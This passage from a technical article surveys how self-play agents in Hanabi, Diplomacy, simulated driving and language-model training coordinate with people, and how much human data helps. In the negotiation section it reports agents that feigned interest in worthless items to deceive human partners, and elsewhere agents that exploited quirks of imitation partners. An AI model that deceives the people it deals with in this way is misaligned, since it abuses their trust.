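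Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second, under a more lenient rule that let teams keep their points after three wrong plays. When the two games were compared on the same deck, Other-Play scored higher in 15 of the 20 comparisons, lower in three, and the same in two. The self-play agent scored about 21 with agents from other runs of the same design, so agents from separate runs can play well together and still be poor partners for people.

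In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Hu, Lerer and colleagues propose a stricter remedy. They train an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if they were chosen at random, while expecting sensible play from then on. A random player's hint about blue still shows which cards are blue, but not whether to play them, so the agent cannot learn a code. It still gives useful hints because it expects its partner to act on the facts they reveal.

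The same paper illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must say which it is. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Self-play pairs use the light and earn 10, but "on" means cat in some runs and dog in others, so agents paired across runs earn 10 or lose 10 about equally often. Agents trained by off-belief learning remove the barrier and earn 5 with a partner from any run.

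Researchers can repeat the procedure to train higher-level agents. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them, so it can infer that its partner probably hinted at a card for a good reason. In theory, each level has only one solution, so separate training runs should all reach it. The table gives average Hanabi scores, with the last column showing games played with a network that imitates people.

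| Training method | With its own copy | With separately trained agents | With the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents had a different network design, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the others. Still, the table shows that an agent can score nearly 21 points without conventions, and that avoiding arbitrary codes makes it a much better partner for the imitation network.

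Neither Other-Play nor off-belief learning would help the two drivers. Left and right are interchangeable, so every policy scores one half on average under Other-Play. Off-belief learning is the same as self-play when both players act once and at the same time, as Hu and colleagues point out for a game with the same scores. These methods can stop agents from inventing needless conventions, but they can't discover an arbitrary human convention.

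### Overcooked and the choice of training partners

Another approach is to change the agent's training partner. Much of this work uses Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare and deliver meals in a shared kitchen. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained a network to imitate human players and then trained an agent with that network as its partner. Carroll's group also found that agents from ordinary self-play did not collaborate well with people, according to *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Their training method has since become a standard point of comparison.

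In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced fictitious co-play, a method that needs no human data. They trained many self-play agents, saved copies from different stages of training, and then trained one new agent to work with all of them. No single convention works with all of these partners, so the new agent has to adapt to each one.

In the driving example, half of such a population would keep left and half would keep right. The new agent would still average 0.5 in a single meeting. But if it met the same partner ten times, it could watch what the partner did the first time and match it afterwards, and so average 0.95. Variety in training can therefore help an agent adapt to a human convention, if it has time to observe one.

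Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, doubt that agents can do without human data when success depends on the particular mistakes people make. But they also found that a simple imitation network often plays worse than the people it copies and behaves oddly in unfamiliar situations. An agent that trains with it can learn to steer it into those situations whenever that raises the score, much as a competitive agent can learn an exploit that works only against a specific opponent. In their tests with simulated people, agents that had trained with a simple imitation network did even worse than self-play agents.

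They reversed the usual order of training by first training a network by self-play in many different kitchens and then adjusting it to imitate people. They reasoned that people are closer to playing perfectly than to playing at random, so the network could use the limited human data to learn how people fall short. Agents that trained with this model of people did better than all the others. The partners in the test were simulated, so it doesn't show how large the benefit would be with real people.

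### Does human data help in Hanabi?

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods on Hanabi. The test partners were "human proxies", networks trained on 101,096 two-player games to imitate people and then improved by self-play with a KL penalty. In most comparisons, the agents being tested could learn from no more than 1,858 human games.

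| Training method | Human games used | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 10.16 |
| Other-Play | 0 | 13.91 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0 | 14.01 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 0 | 21.04 |
| Imitation only | 1,858 | 2.12 |
| Imitation, then self-play with a KL penalty | 1,858 | 12.76 |
| Training with an imitation network as partner | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Training with an imitation network as partner | 101,096 | 22.59 |

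When few human games were available, the best method used none of them. Training with an imitation network did best with the full collection, but that agent had an advantage in this test because its training partner and the proxies had learned from the same games. The agents also differed in network design, so we can't attribute every difference to the human data. Fictitious co-play did only slightly better than Other-Play, even though its agent had trained with 144 saved partners.

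The proxies scored well with pure imitation networks when those networks did not break down completely, and their most probable action matched the person's choice in about 63 per cent of situations. But they represent one community, whose members follow the same written set of strategies. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate check is to have the proxies play with people.

In 2022, Hu and colleagues ran experiments that included real players. They trained an imitation network on about 235,000 games from an online platform, then trained an agent with that network as its partner. The agent and the network scored 23.19 together, while two copies of the network scored 19.72. The researchers suspected that the agent had partly learned to exploit the network's quirks.

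They therefore built another agent, piKL3, in three steps. First, they modeled people of different skill levels, using search with KL penalties of different strengths. Next, they trained an agent to work with these models while staying fairly close to human play. Finally, they added another search during games, which helped the agent avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Fifty-six volunteers each played one game with each agent and one with a human expert, without knowing which was which.

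| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Two newcomers count only toward the total. The agents' lead over the human experts is uncertain, because the standard errors of the overall averages are 1.3 to 1.5 points. But the experts did far better with other experts than with beginners. People also coordinate badly when they don't share conventions, so an agent can't learn a single human way of playing Hanabi.

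In a further test, experts who played repeatedly with both agents averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the simpler agent, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiments did not include an agent trained without human data.

A written description can also convey a convention. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) reports that people coordinated much better with Hanabi agents when they knew the verbal instructions used to train the agents. In the tests by Dizdarević and colleagues, the language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 points with the two-player proxies, and 9.91 when the prompt also described their community's conventions. The higher score is still less than half of off-belief learning's average, and DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games.

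### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy mixes cooperation and competition. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres. Each turn, all players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from their moves.

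Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human games or extra rewards. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so a network suggests some of them. The program then looks one turn ahead and uses regret minimisation, as Libratus did in poker, to calculate an approximate equilibrium among these suggestions. During training, it also changes the orders of a few neighbouring units and keeps any change that improves the result.

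In a two-player, zero-sum version, France against Austria, DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria against top players of this version. It averaged 73 per cent as France, the harder side. The players could practise against it first, so surprise alone is unlikely to explain the result. DORA was still exploitable, since an attacker trained against a fixed copy won about 90 per cent of games. Its success shows that a huge number of possible actions doesn't by itself make human data necessary.

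With seven players, the outcome depended on who else was playing. If no one wins outright, a player's score is

C² / (sum of all players' C²),

where C is the number of supply centres that the player controls. Seven equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3 per cent. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent among six copies of another. Two of the agents in these tests had learned from people. DipNet, which Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) presented in *No Press Diplomacy*, learned from more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot combines networks trained on human games with a one-turn search.

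| Single agent | Other six players | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| The other DORA | DORA from the original run | 3.2% |

DORA could outscore DipNet but not SearchBot, and SearchBot did terribly among copies of DORA. The last two rows are the most informative, because both agents were trained with the same method and neither had seen human data. Each did badly among copies of the other, much like the separately trained Hanabi agents. A difference in skill can't explain this, since each agent would have to be much weaker than the other.

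Private conventions can explain why self-play agents fail to cooperate with people. In Diplomacy, two players who want to attack a third must settle which of them attacks and which supports. Either arrangement works, but the plan fails if both attack or both support. Six copies of DORA will tend to follow the same convention, while an outsider keeps supporting moves that the copies never make.

### Keeping Diplomacy agents close to human play

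Starting from weights trained on human data would be enough for the two drivers. If both began by keeping right 90 per cent of the time, self-play would train them to always keep right. Diplomacy involves far more choices, and later training can undo the ones learned from people. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) compared agents that relied on human data to different degrees by having each play games with a mixed population of other agents.

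| Agent | Use of human data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting weights | 15% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting weights, and suggested moves in training games | 20% |
| Diplodocus-High | KL penalty throughout training | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | KL penalty throughout training, weaker for some players | 29% |

Starting from human play raised the score by only about two points, roughly as much as chance could. DNVI, like DORA, got steadily worse at predicting human moves during self-play. Agents that kept using human data throughout training scored much higher. The population they played in probably favoured human conventions, because most earlier Diplomacy agents had learned from people. The search methods also differed, so the KL penalty may not explain the whole improvement.

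Dizdarević and colleagues found a similar pattern in Hanabi. When they started self-play from a policy that imitated people and removed the penalty, the resulting policies were weak, incompatible with people, or both.

Diplodocus uses human data mainly to predict other players. During its search, it assigns each player a random penalty weight λ between 0.0001 and 0.1. The larger the λ, the more closely a player follows human habits instead of pursuing its own score. Diplodocus itself normally plays with λ = 0.0001, so it mostly pursues its own score.

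Suppose people give a certain order one time in 1,000, and it would raise a player's expected score by five percentage points. Diplodocus models a player with λ = 0.1 as giving that order about one time in 600. When Diplodocus chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, it would give that order almost every time, so it can account for human habits without copying them.

The researchers tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Every game had one agent and six people, and no one knew which player was the agent. Each agent played 50 games.

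| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| Agent trained with imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The ranks come from Elo ratings, which account for the strength of the opponents and the country each participant played. The standard errors are about four points, so the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people. DORA's score of 13 per cent is close to an equal share. It had beaten top players in the two-player game, but in the full game it did no better than an ordinary participant.

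Three expert players also judged the agents' moves without knowing which agent had made them. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. This suggests people could make sense of its play, although three judges is a small sample.

### Choosing a convention from a few observations

An agent may not need much human data if the data only has to show which convention to use. In 2019, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich proposed observationally augmented self-play. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the agent learns by self-play but is also trained to imitate a small number of actions by its future partners. This makes it more likely to settle on a convention that those partners use.

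For the two drivers, one observation could be enough to settle which side to use. When the agent chooses each side with probability one half, self-play favors neither. If the agent sees one person keep right, the imitation loss shifts it slightly toward the right, and self-play then strengthens that preference until the agent always keeps right. An agent trained by imitation alone would need many observations to become confident about the same choice. With ten independent choices of this kind, ten well-chosen observations could identify one convention out of 1,024.

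Hanabi's conventions are harder to identify because the meaning of a hint can depend on the cards already on the table and on what the players did before. This may be why 1,858 games were not enough for the methods in the 2025 comparison to match off-belief learning. The observations must also come from people who follow the same conventions as the agent's partners. If half of the observed drivers were British and half were French, the data alone would not show which side of the road to use, and the agent would need to know which country it was in.

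## How much human data does it take to make self-play look human?

Driving depends on conventions, such as who goes first at a junction, so a driving policy trained by self-play may have the same trouble with people as self-play agents do in Hanabi and Diplomacy. Researchers have measured the effect of human data more directly in simulated driving than in any of the games so far. One group trained policies without any recorded human driving, and another varied the amount of recorded driving from ten minutes to thirty hours.

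### Driving without demonstrations

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained at Apple without any recordings of people. In a simulator called GIGAFLOW, up to 150 agents share a map, and one small network controls all of them, from pedestrians to large vehicles. The agents start in random places with random destinations. They drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight GPUs. The developers stretched and flipped eight synthetic maps to make 128 versions.

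The agents learned to take turns when two lanes merged, turn across oncoming traffic, and turn round when an accident blocked the road. They mastered many of these skills only after at least 90 million kilometres. The developers then tested the policy on three public benchmarks without further training.

| Benchmark | Other cars | GIGAFLOW policy | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three route sets) | Rule-based, in hand-designed situations | 94.7 | 88.3 |
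| nuPlan | Rule-based, placed as in recorded traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Rule-based, following recorded paths | 99.2 | 94.3 |

Waymax has no overall score, so the developers devised their own. In both nuPlan and Waymax, a formula set the speed of the other cars, although the developers describe these tests on recorded scenes as taking place "amidst human drivers". The results show that the policy copes with unfamiliar traffic on real road layouts, but not that it can share a road with people.

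When every car was driven by a copy of the same policy, set to drive cautiously, the cars averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. However, the copies may rely on conventions that people don't share, so they may not do as well among human drivers.

Another test measures realism by how likely the simulated drivers were to do what the real ones did. The GIGAFLOW policy scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for recorded human driving, 0.66 for the best imitation model and 0.50 for a policy that keeps everyone still. Speed was one of its least human features, scoring 0.26 against 0.56 for the human recordings. In Waymax, the policy drove about 7 per cent farther than the people had in the same time.

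### Nine reward terms

GIGAFLOW's designers put human preferences into the reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call it "minimalistic", while Cornelisse and colleagues count "nine individually tuned reward terms". It is the sum

R = goal + collision + off-road + comfort + lane + velocity + reverse + stop line + time.

An agent earns 1 point for each waypoint or destination it reaches. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration or steering, reversing, and crossing a stop line at a red light. The lane term favours staying near the centre of a lane and facing its direction of travel. The last term is a small time penalty that applies only while the vehicle is moving, so that agents will wait when they need to.

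The lane term gives the two drivers a reason to prefer left or right. The map shows the direction of each lane, and the reward penalizes driving against it. At the highest setting, an agent driving the wrong way at 36 km/h loses about 0.28 points a second, so in four seconds it loses more than it earns by reaching a destination. The agents don't have to discover which side people use, and the same policy can drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore.

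At the lowest setting, the penalty for the same offence is 0.00025 points a second, and an agent might well commit it. The developers drew most of the weights at random for each agent, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights or drove into oncoming traffic. Each agent received its own weights but not the others', so it had to learn to drive among many kinds of driver, as in fictitious co-play. The developers also programmed up to 5 per cent of agents to be occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10 per cent to brake sharply for no reason.

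Some of the tuning is done outside the reward. GIGAFLOW discounts future points by 0.1 per cent per 0.3-second step, so waiting at a light reduces the value of reaching a destination by about 3 per cent after ten seconds and 18 per cent after a minute. An agent that loses 0.1 points for running a red light would score higher by waiting if the wait is ten seconds, but by running the light if it is a minute. The developers capped red lights at ten seconds in training so that the agents would not learn to run them.

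### From ten minutes to thirty hours of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues used a much simpler reward and let human data supply the conventions. They worked with the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, and trained their agents in two stages:

1. They trained a policy to imitate the driver of the recording car in 67, 200, 1,200 or 12,000 scenes. This gave roughly 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours or 30 hours of driving, all by expert human drivers.
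2. They froze this policy and trained a new network by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. An agent earned +1 for coming within two metres of its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road.

The second network started from random weights, so the demonstrations affected it only through a KL penalty. Its training cost was

cost = PPO cost + λ · average KL(h ‖ π),

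where h is the frozen imitation policy, π is the policy in training and λ is 0.075. This is the forward form of the penalty. With λ set to zero, the method becomes pure self-play. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The researchers then tested each policy on 10,000 new scenes. The policy drove one car, and everyone else repeated their recorded movements. For comparison, the researchers also tested SMART, a model trained only by imitation. SMART trained on the full dataset of 52 days of driving, 2,500 times as much as 30 minutes.

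| Training | Human driving | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-play | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with KL penalty | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with KL penalty | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with KL penalty | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with KL penalty | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation only (SMART) | 30 minutes | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
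| Imitation only (SMART) | 30 hours | 6.8% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Imitation only (SMART) | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of the imitation model trained on the full dataset. More data made no clear difference, since the last three self-play results are within each other's margins of error.

The imitation policy behind the 30-minute result drove poorly on its own, reaching its destination without an incident in only 37 per cent of scenes. The self-play agent it guided did so in 97 per cent. Self-play can evidently correct for a good deal of poor driving in the policy that guides it towards human habits.

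### What the collision figures leave out

A collision counts as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving towards it. The agent with ten minutes of human data had more collisions than the pure self-play agent, but fewer that were its fault. Subtracting at-fault collisions from all collisions leaves a rate of 0.6 per cent for pure self-play and 2.5 per cent with ten minutes of data, falling to 1.3, 1.0 and 0.6 per cent as the data increases.

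A likely reason is that the recorded cars cannot react. Each left room for the human driver whom the agent replaces, so it will hit an agent that drives more slowly or stops where that person did not. This may raise a cautious agent's total collision rate, while the at-fault rate may make the agent look safer than it is. With 30 minutes of data, the total collision rate falls modestly, from 2.7 to 2.0 per cent, with margins of about half a point each, and it keeps falling as more data is added.

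Agents trained with human data had more off-road events than agents trained without it, at every amount tested. Part of the cause may be the human driving they copied. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drivers' own movements in the simulator, 0.8 per cent of the drives counted as off-road, and 1.2 per cent did after rounding to the agent's available actions. Some of these drives may have counted as off-road only because of errors in the maps.

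The two effects nearly cancel. The agent trained by pure self-play reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in 96.7 per cent of scenes, compared with 96.8 per cent for the agent with 30 minutes of human data and 94.1 per cent for the agent with ten minutes.

Doing well among recorded cars also doesn't prove that an agent can deal with people. The researchers trained other agents directly against recordings, and these had at-fault rates of only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent in that test, better than any agent in the table. Their rates rose to 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when they drove with copies of themselves. Training against recorded cars seems to prepare agents mainly for traffic that doesn't react to them.

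### The human data in the starting scenes

Even pure self-play in this experiment used human data, because every run took its road maps, starting positions and destinations from the recordings. Each car began in the lane a person had chosen, facing the right way, and headed for the place that person had reached nine seconds later. These starting positions and destinations supply much of what a driver needs to know about lanes.

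"Thirty minutes of human data" refers only to the driving that the agent was trained to resemble. The largest runs also used 50,000 scenes taken from 125 hours of traffic, and the number of scenes mattered more than these demonstrations. The table shows at-fault collisions in the 200 test scenes where the recording car's path crossed other paths most often.

| Scenes used for self-play | No demonstrations | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
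|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

Increasing the number of scenes from 10 to 1,000 removed over four fifths of these collisions, with or without human demonstrations. At any given number of scenes, adding 30 minutes of demonstrations removed between a fifth and a half of them. Three hours did slightly worse than 30 minutes in every row. The researchers list a single random seed, so each figure probably comes from one training run, and a repeat could change the order.

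In these harder scenes, the advantage of penalized self-play over imitation nearly disappeared. SMART with the full dataset had an at-fault rate of 2.7 per cent, against 2.1 to 3.0 per cent for the penalized self-play agents with 50,000 scenes. The demonstrations also had a smaller effect when the other cars could react. Among rule-based cars that brake for the vehicle ahead, the rate was 3.8 per cent for pure self-play, 2.8 per cent for agents with 30 minutes of human data and 3.6 per cent for those with 3 hours.

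Cornelisse and colleagues also report two different at-fault collision rates for pure self-play on the ordinary test scenes, 2.1 per cent in their main results and 0.5 to 1 per cent in their discussion of the number of scenes. If the lower figure were right, human driving data would have added little. Their analysis of crash severity supports the higher figure, since it lists 213 at-fault collisions in 10,000 scenes.

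### How pure self-play drives

The agents trained without demonstrations drove fast, squeezed through narrow gaps, cut in and often failed to give way. They finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, while agents with demonstrations took 6.4 seconds. They were on average 13.3 metres from where the human driver would have been along the direction of travel, and 2.4 metres sideways. For agents with 30 minutes of demonstrations, these distances were 5.6 and 1.3 metres.

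This style follows from the reward. Training discounted future points by 1 per cent per step, so arriving after 38 steps was worth 0.68 and arriving after 64 was worth 0.53. If the slow drive is perfectly safe and a crash on the fast drive comes at about the time the car would have arrived, the fast drive has the higher average reward at any crash risk below about 11 per cent. That is more risk than a sensible person would accept to save two and a half seconds.

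Fast driving works among copies that are equally quick to react and expect the same of others. A person who meets such a car has to brake hard or guess what it will do. Its crashes are also worse. In 23 per cent of its at-fault collisions, the impact changed the agent's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises sharply. With demonstrations, the share was 2 per cent. (The reported average for pure self-play, 2.1 metres per second, is too low to fit its reported shares of severe crashes, so the exact sizes are uncertain.)

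Fixing this haste may not require human data. A discount closer to 1, or a reward for comfort like GIGAFLOW's, might also slow the agents down. The researchers used the same discount for both kinds of agent and did not report trying another. Some of the effect they attribute to demonstrations may therefore come from offsetting a discount that favors haste, much as discounting distorted play in Generals.io.

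Pure self-play scored 0.680 on the realism test. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data raised the score to 0.725, which closed 60 per cent of the gap to SMART, an imitation model that scored 0.755 with the full dataset. Further data did not help, which the researchers attributed to the quality of the imitation policy. SMART looked the most human but still crashed more often than the penalized agents in the main test, so realism and safety are partly separate.

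### Earlier agents with a human anchor

Cornelisse and Vinitsky combined self-play with a pull towards human driving in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024). Their agents drove more like people and coordinated better with recorded traffic than agents trained without it. But their simulator ran at only 2,000 steps a second, and five days of training produced 140 million steps in 200 scenes. The 2026 experiment had over 140 times as many steps, which made it practical to compare different amounts of human data.

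Chang and colleagues took the opposite approach to data in *SPACeR* (2025), drawing agents towards SMART, a large model that had learned from all 500,000 scenes. They describe their agents as competitive with the best imitation models. Running a model that large during training takes a lot of compute, and they stopped at a billion steps. Their pedestrians and cyclists also followed recordings during training. Agents could learn about human behaviour from them as well as from SMART, so it's unclear from the study how much SMART contributed.

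*TerraZero* (2026), which presents a driving simulator for self-play without demonstrations, argues that an imitation penalty ties agents to the driving in the logs and keeps self-play from exploring beyond it. But the penalized agents avoided collisions better than the policies they were anchored to, so the penalty constrains them only loosely. Exploration is also less useful in driving than in Go, because even a brilliant manoeuvre can be dangerous if no other driver expects it.

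### Rewards or demonstrations?

Hand-written rewards can replace demonstrations when designers know the convention, can state it as a formula and have a simulator that can measure whether an agent follows it. Rules about lane direction and red lights meet these conditions. It is harder to write down how large a gap to leave or when to let another driver in, but demonstrations can convey these conventions without anyone defining them.

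Designers can adjust a policy's driving style through rewards, whereas demonstrations fix it at whatever the recorded drivers did. GIGAFLOW's network receives the reward weights as input, so changing them can make the same policy more cautious or more willing to turn round in the road, with no further training.

Computing for GIGAFLOW's final run cost only about $8,000, at the developers' rate of $5 per million kilometres. Expert work is the larger cost. The developers chose the reward terms and their ranges, trained many policies, watched videos of the crashes and looked for bugs in the simulator. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to follow the same approach with other software, as a step towards driving in Tartu, Estonia. Its policies did not reach GIGAFLOW's performance, although changing the reward weights altered their driving as intended.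 The researchers had made major changes to the training, so the shortfall is only weak evidence that the method is hard to reproduce.

Thirty minutes of human driving takes comparatively little effort to collect, but someone must still record the scenes in which the agents practise, and the agents may pick up human faults. Nobody has compared the nine reward terms with thirty minutes of demonstrations in the same simulator, with the same maps and amount of practice. Neither group tested its cars with people who could react to them.

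The two methods can also work together. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest adjusting the reward weights until their policy drives as much like a recorded human driver as possible. This might take very little human data, since there are only about a dozen weights to set, but the policy could only be as humanlike as the best weights allow.

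## Does a language model's training on human text limit what self-play finds?

The driving agents needed only thirty minutes of recorded driving to behave more like people. A language model starts with far more human data, because it first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, including game guides, poker theory and players' arguments about cheese strategies. Its policy gives a probability to each possible next word. A language model that then learns by self-play therefore resembles an agent with a very broad human prior. That prior might supply ideas that other agents need millions of games to find, or it might keep the model from finding ideas nobody has written down.

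Language models with and without training on human text are hard to compare cleanly in self-play, because a model that has never seen text can't read a game's rules or name a move. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect.

### Negotiators that drifted from English

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own values for the items, which added up to 10 points and were hidden from the other agent. Both scored zero if they failed to agree. They first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so they used reinforcement learning to train it to bargain for points.

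When two copies of the model learned together, their messages diverged from human language, even though both started from weights trained on human text. The reward depended only on the deal, so it did not penalize departures from English as long as the copies could still use the messages to negotiate. To prevent this, Lewis and colleagues froze one partner as an imitation of people and gave the learning agent one imitation update after every four reinforcement learning updates. They did not report whether either remedy would have been enough on its own.

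The table shows average scores, counting failed negotiations as zero. "Look-ahead" means the agent simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing a message.

| Agent | Points against the imitation agent | Points against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Imitation with look-ahead | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
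| Reinforcement learning with look-ahead | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning helped a great deal against the imitation agent but not against people. The trained agents often rephrased the same demand every turn, which worked on the imitation agent, but people tended to walk away. So the tactic was partly an exploit specific to the imitation agent.

The agents also feigned interest in items they didn't value so they could "concede" them later. In one negotiation, an agent that valued only the two hats asked for the hats and four books, gave up the books, and got all 10 points. Lewis and colleagues say people in the training data were generally honest, so this tactic was probably rare there, but they don't report how often people or agents used it. This agent also had both reinforcement learning and look-ahead, so we can't tell which one produced the tactic.

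### Zero-sum games as practice in reasoning

More recent projects use self-play to improve a model's reasoning in general. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had one language model play both sides of noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and only the result of the game earned a reward. One seat may have an advantage, so training used

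A = R − b,

where R is the result and b is the average result for that seat in that game. If the first player averages +0.3, a win counts as +0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

Self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion weights, from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 "expert" games reached 39.7 per cent. But a larger language model played those games, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of human demonstrations.

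Another copy was trained against a fixed opponent, a version of Google's Gemini. Its win rate rose from zero to 62.5 per cent, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that this copy had learned to exploit its opponent.

The researchers used another language model to look for three patterns in the model's reasoning, including working through cases and calculating expected values. Late in training, expected values appeared in 78 per cent of the games and 28 per cent of the mathematics solutions. Textbooks teach these methods, so self-play seems to have made the model use familiar methods more often. The model had little chance to discover new strategies, because people have already solved noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker completely.

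Some of the improvement may come from learning to give valid answers. Before training, the model won 17.5 per cent of its games of noughts and crosses against a stronger Gemini model, while a player making random moves won 24.5 per cent, so the model was probably making many invalid moves. Self-play also did much less for a model that had already learned to reason at length, raising its average from 60.4 to 61.8 per cent.

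Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, argue that rewarding only wins can teach tricks specific to one game. A model may learn that a king beats a queen, which is useless in mathematics, and earn as much for it as for a sound calculation. They therefore changed the advantage to

new A = A · φ + 0.2 · ψ.

GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, scored each game's reasoning for how general it was (φ, from 0 to 1) and how well it developed over the game (ψ, from −1 to 1). If a player wins using a card-specific rule of thumb and its reasoning gets a φ of zero, the model learns nothing from the win itself.

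On problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition, their model scored 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the untrained model and 45 per cent for their own run of SPIRAL. SPIRAL's low score suggests that ordinary self-play teaches tricks that don't transfer, but Liu and colleagues reported 61.6 per cent for SPIRAL on the same competition. The evidence depends on which run of SPIRAL is more representative.

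The scoring also adds more human influence, because GPT-4 learned from human text and probably gives higher scores to reasoning that people would recognize as sound. Unusual reasoning that wins games could get a low score, so this method might improve the model's mathematics while narrowing its range of strategies.

### Strategies written as code

In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), a language model writes programs that play a game. One test game was Car Tag, in which one simulated car chases another. In the simplest version, the model is given both cars' programs and the score, rewrites one car's program, and then does the same for the other car's. Another version collects programs that differ from earlier ones, regardless of how well they perform. A third keeps a new program if it is novel or outperforms the most similar program in the collection.

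Dharna, Lu and Clune argue that ordinary self-play gets stuck because it explores only when doing so soon helps it win. A neural network that drives in circles would have to change its steering gradually to reach a different plan, and would go through many bad plans on the way. A language model can write the new plan in one step. The methods used in its programs for Car Tag included simple rules, tree search and reinforcement learning, and the best programs beat strong ones designed by people.

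The researchers compared the three versions with human-designed programs and with a language model that rewrote programs without seeing any results. They cite earlier studies for the claim that ordinary self-play produces little variety. They judged novelty partly by comparing the text of the programs, but two programs with very different code may drive in much the same way.

In this case human text probably widened the search, because it gave the model many kinds of algorithm to try. But people invented those kinds, so their variety doesn't show that the model went beyond human knowledge.

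### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Many more experiments have trained language models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. These experiments test whether reward can teach a model something it hadn't learned from human text, although they aren't self-play because the model works alone.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

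1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

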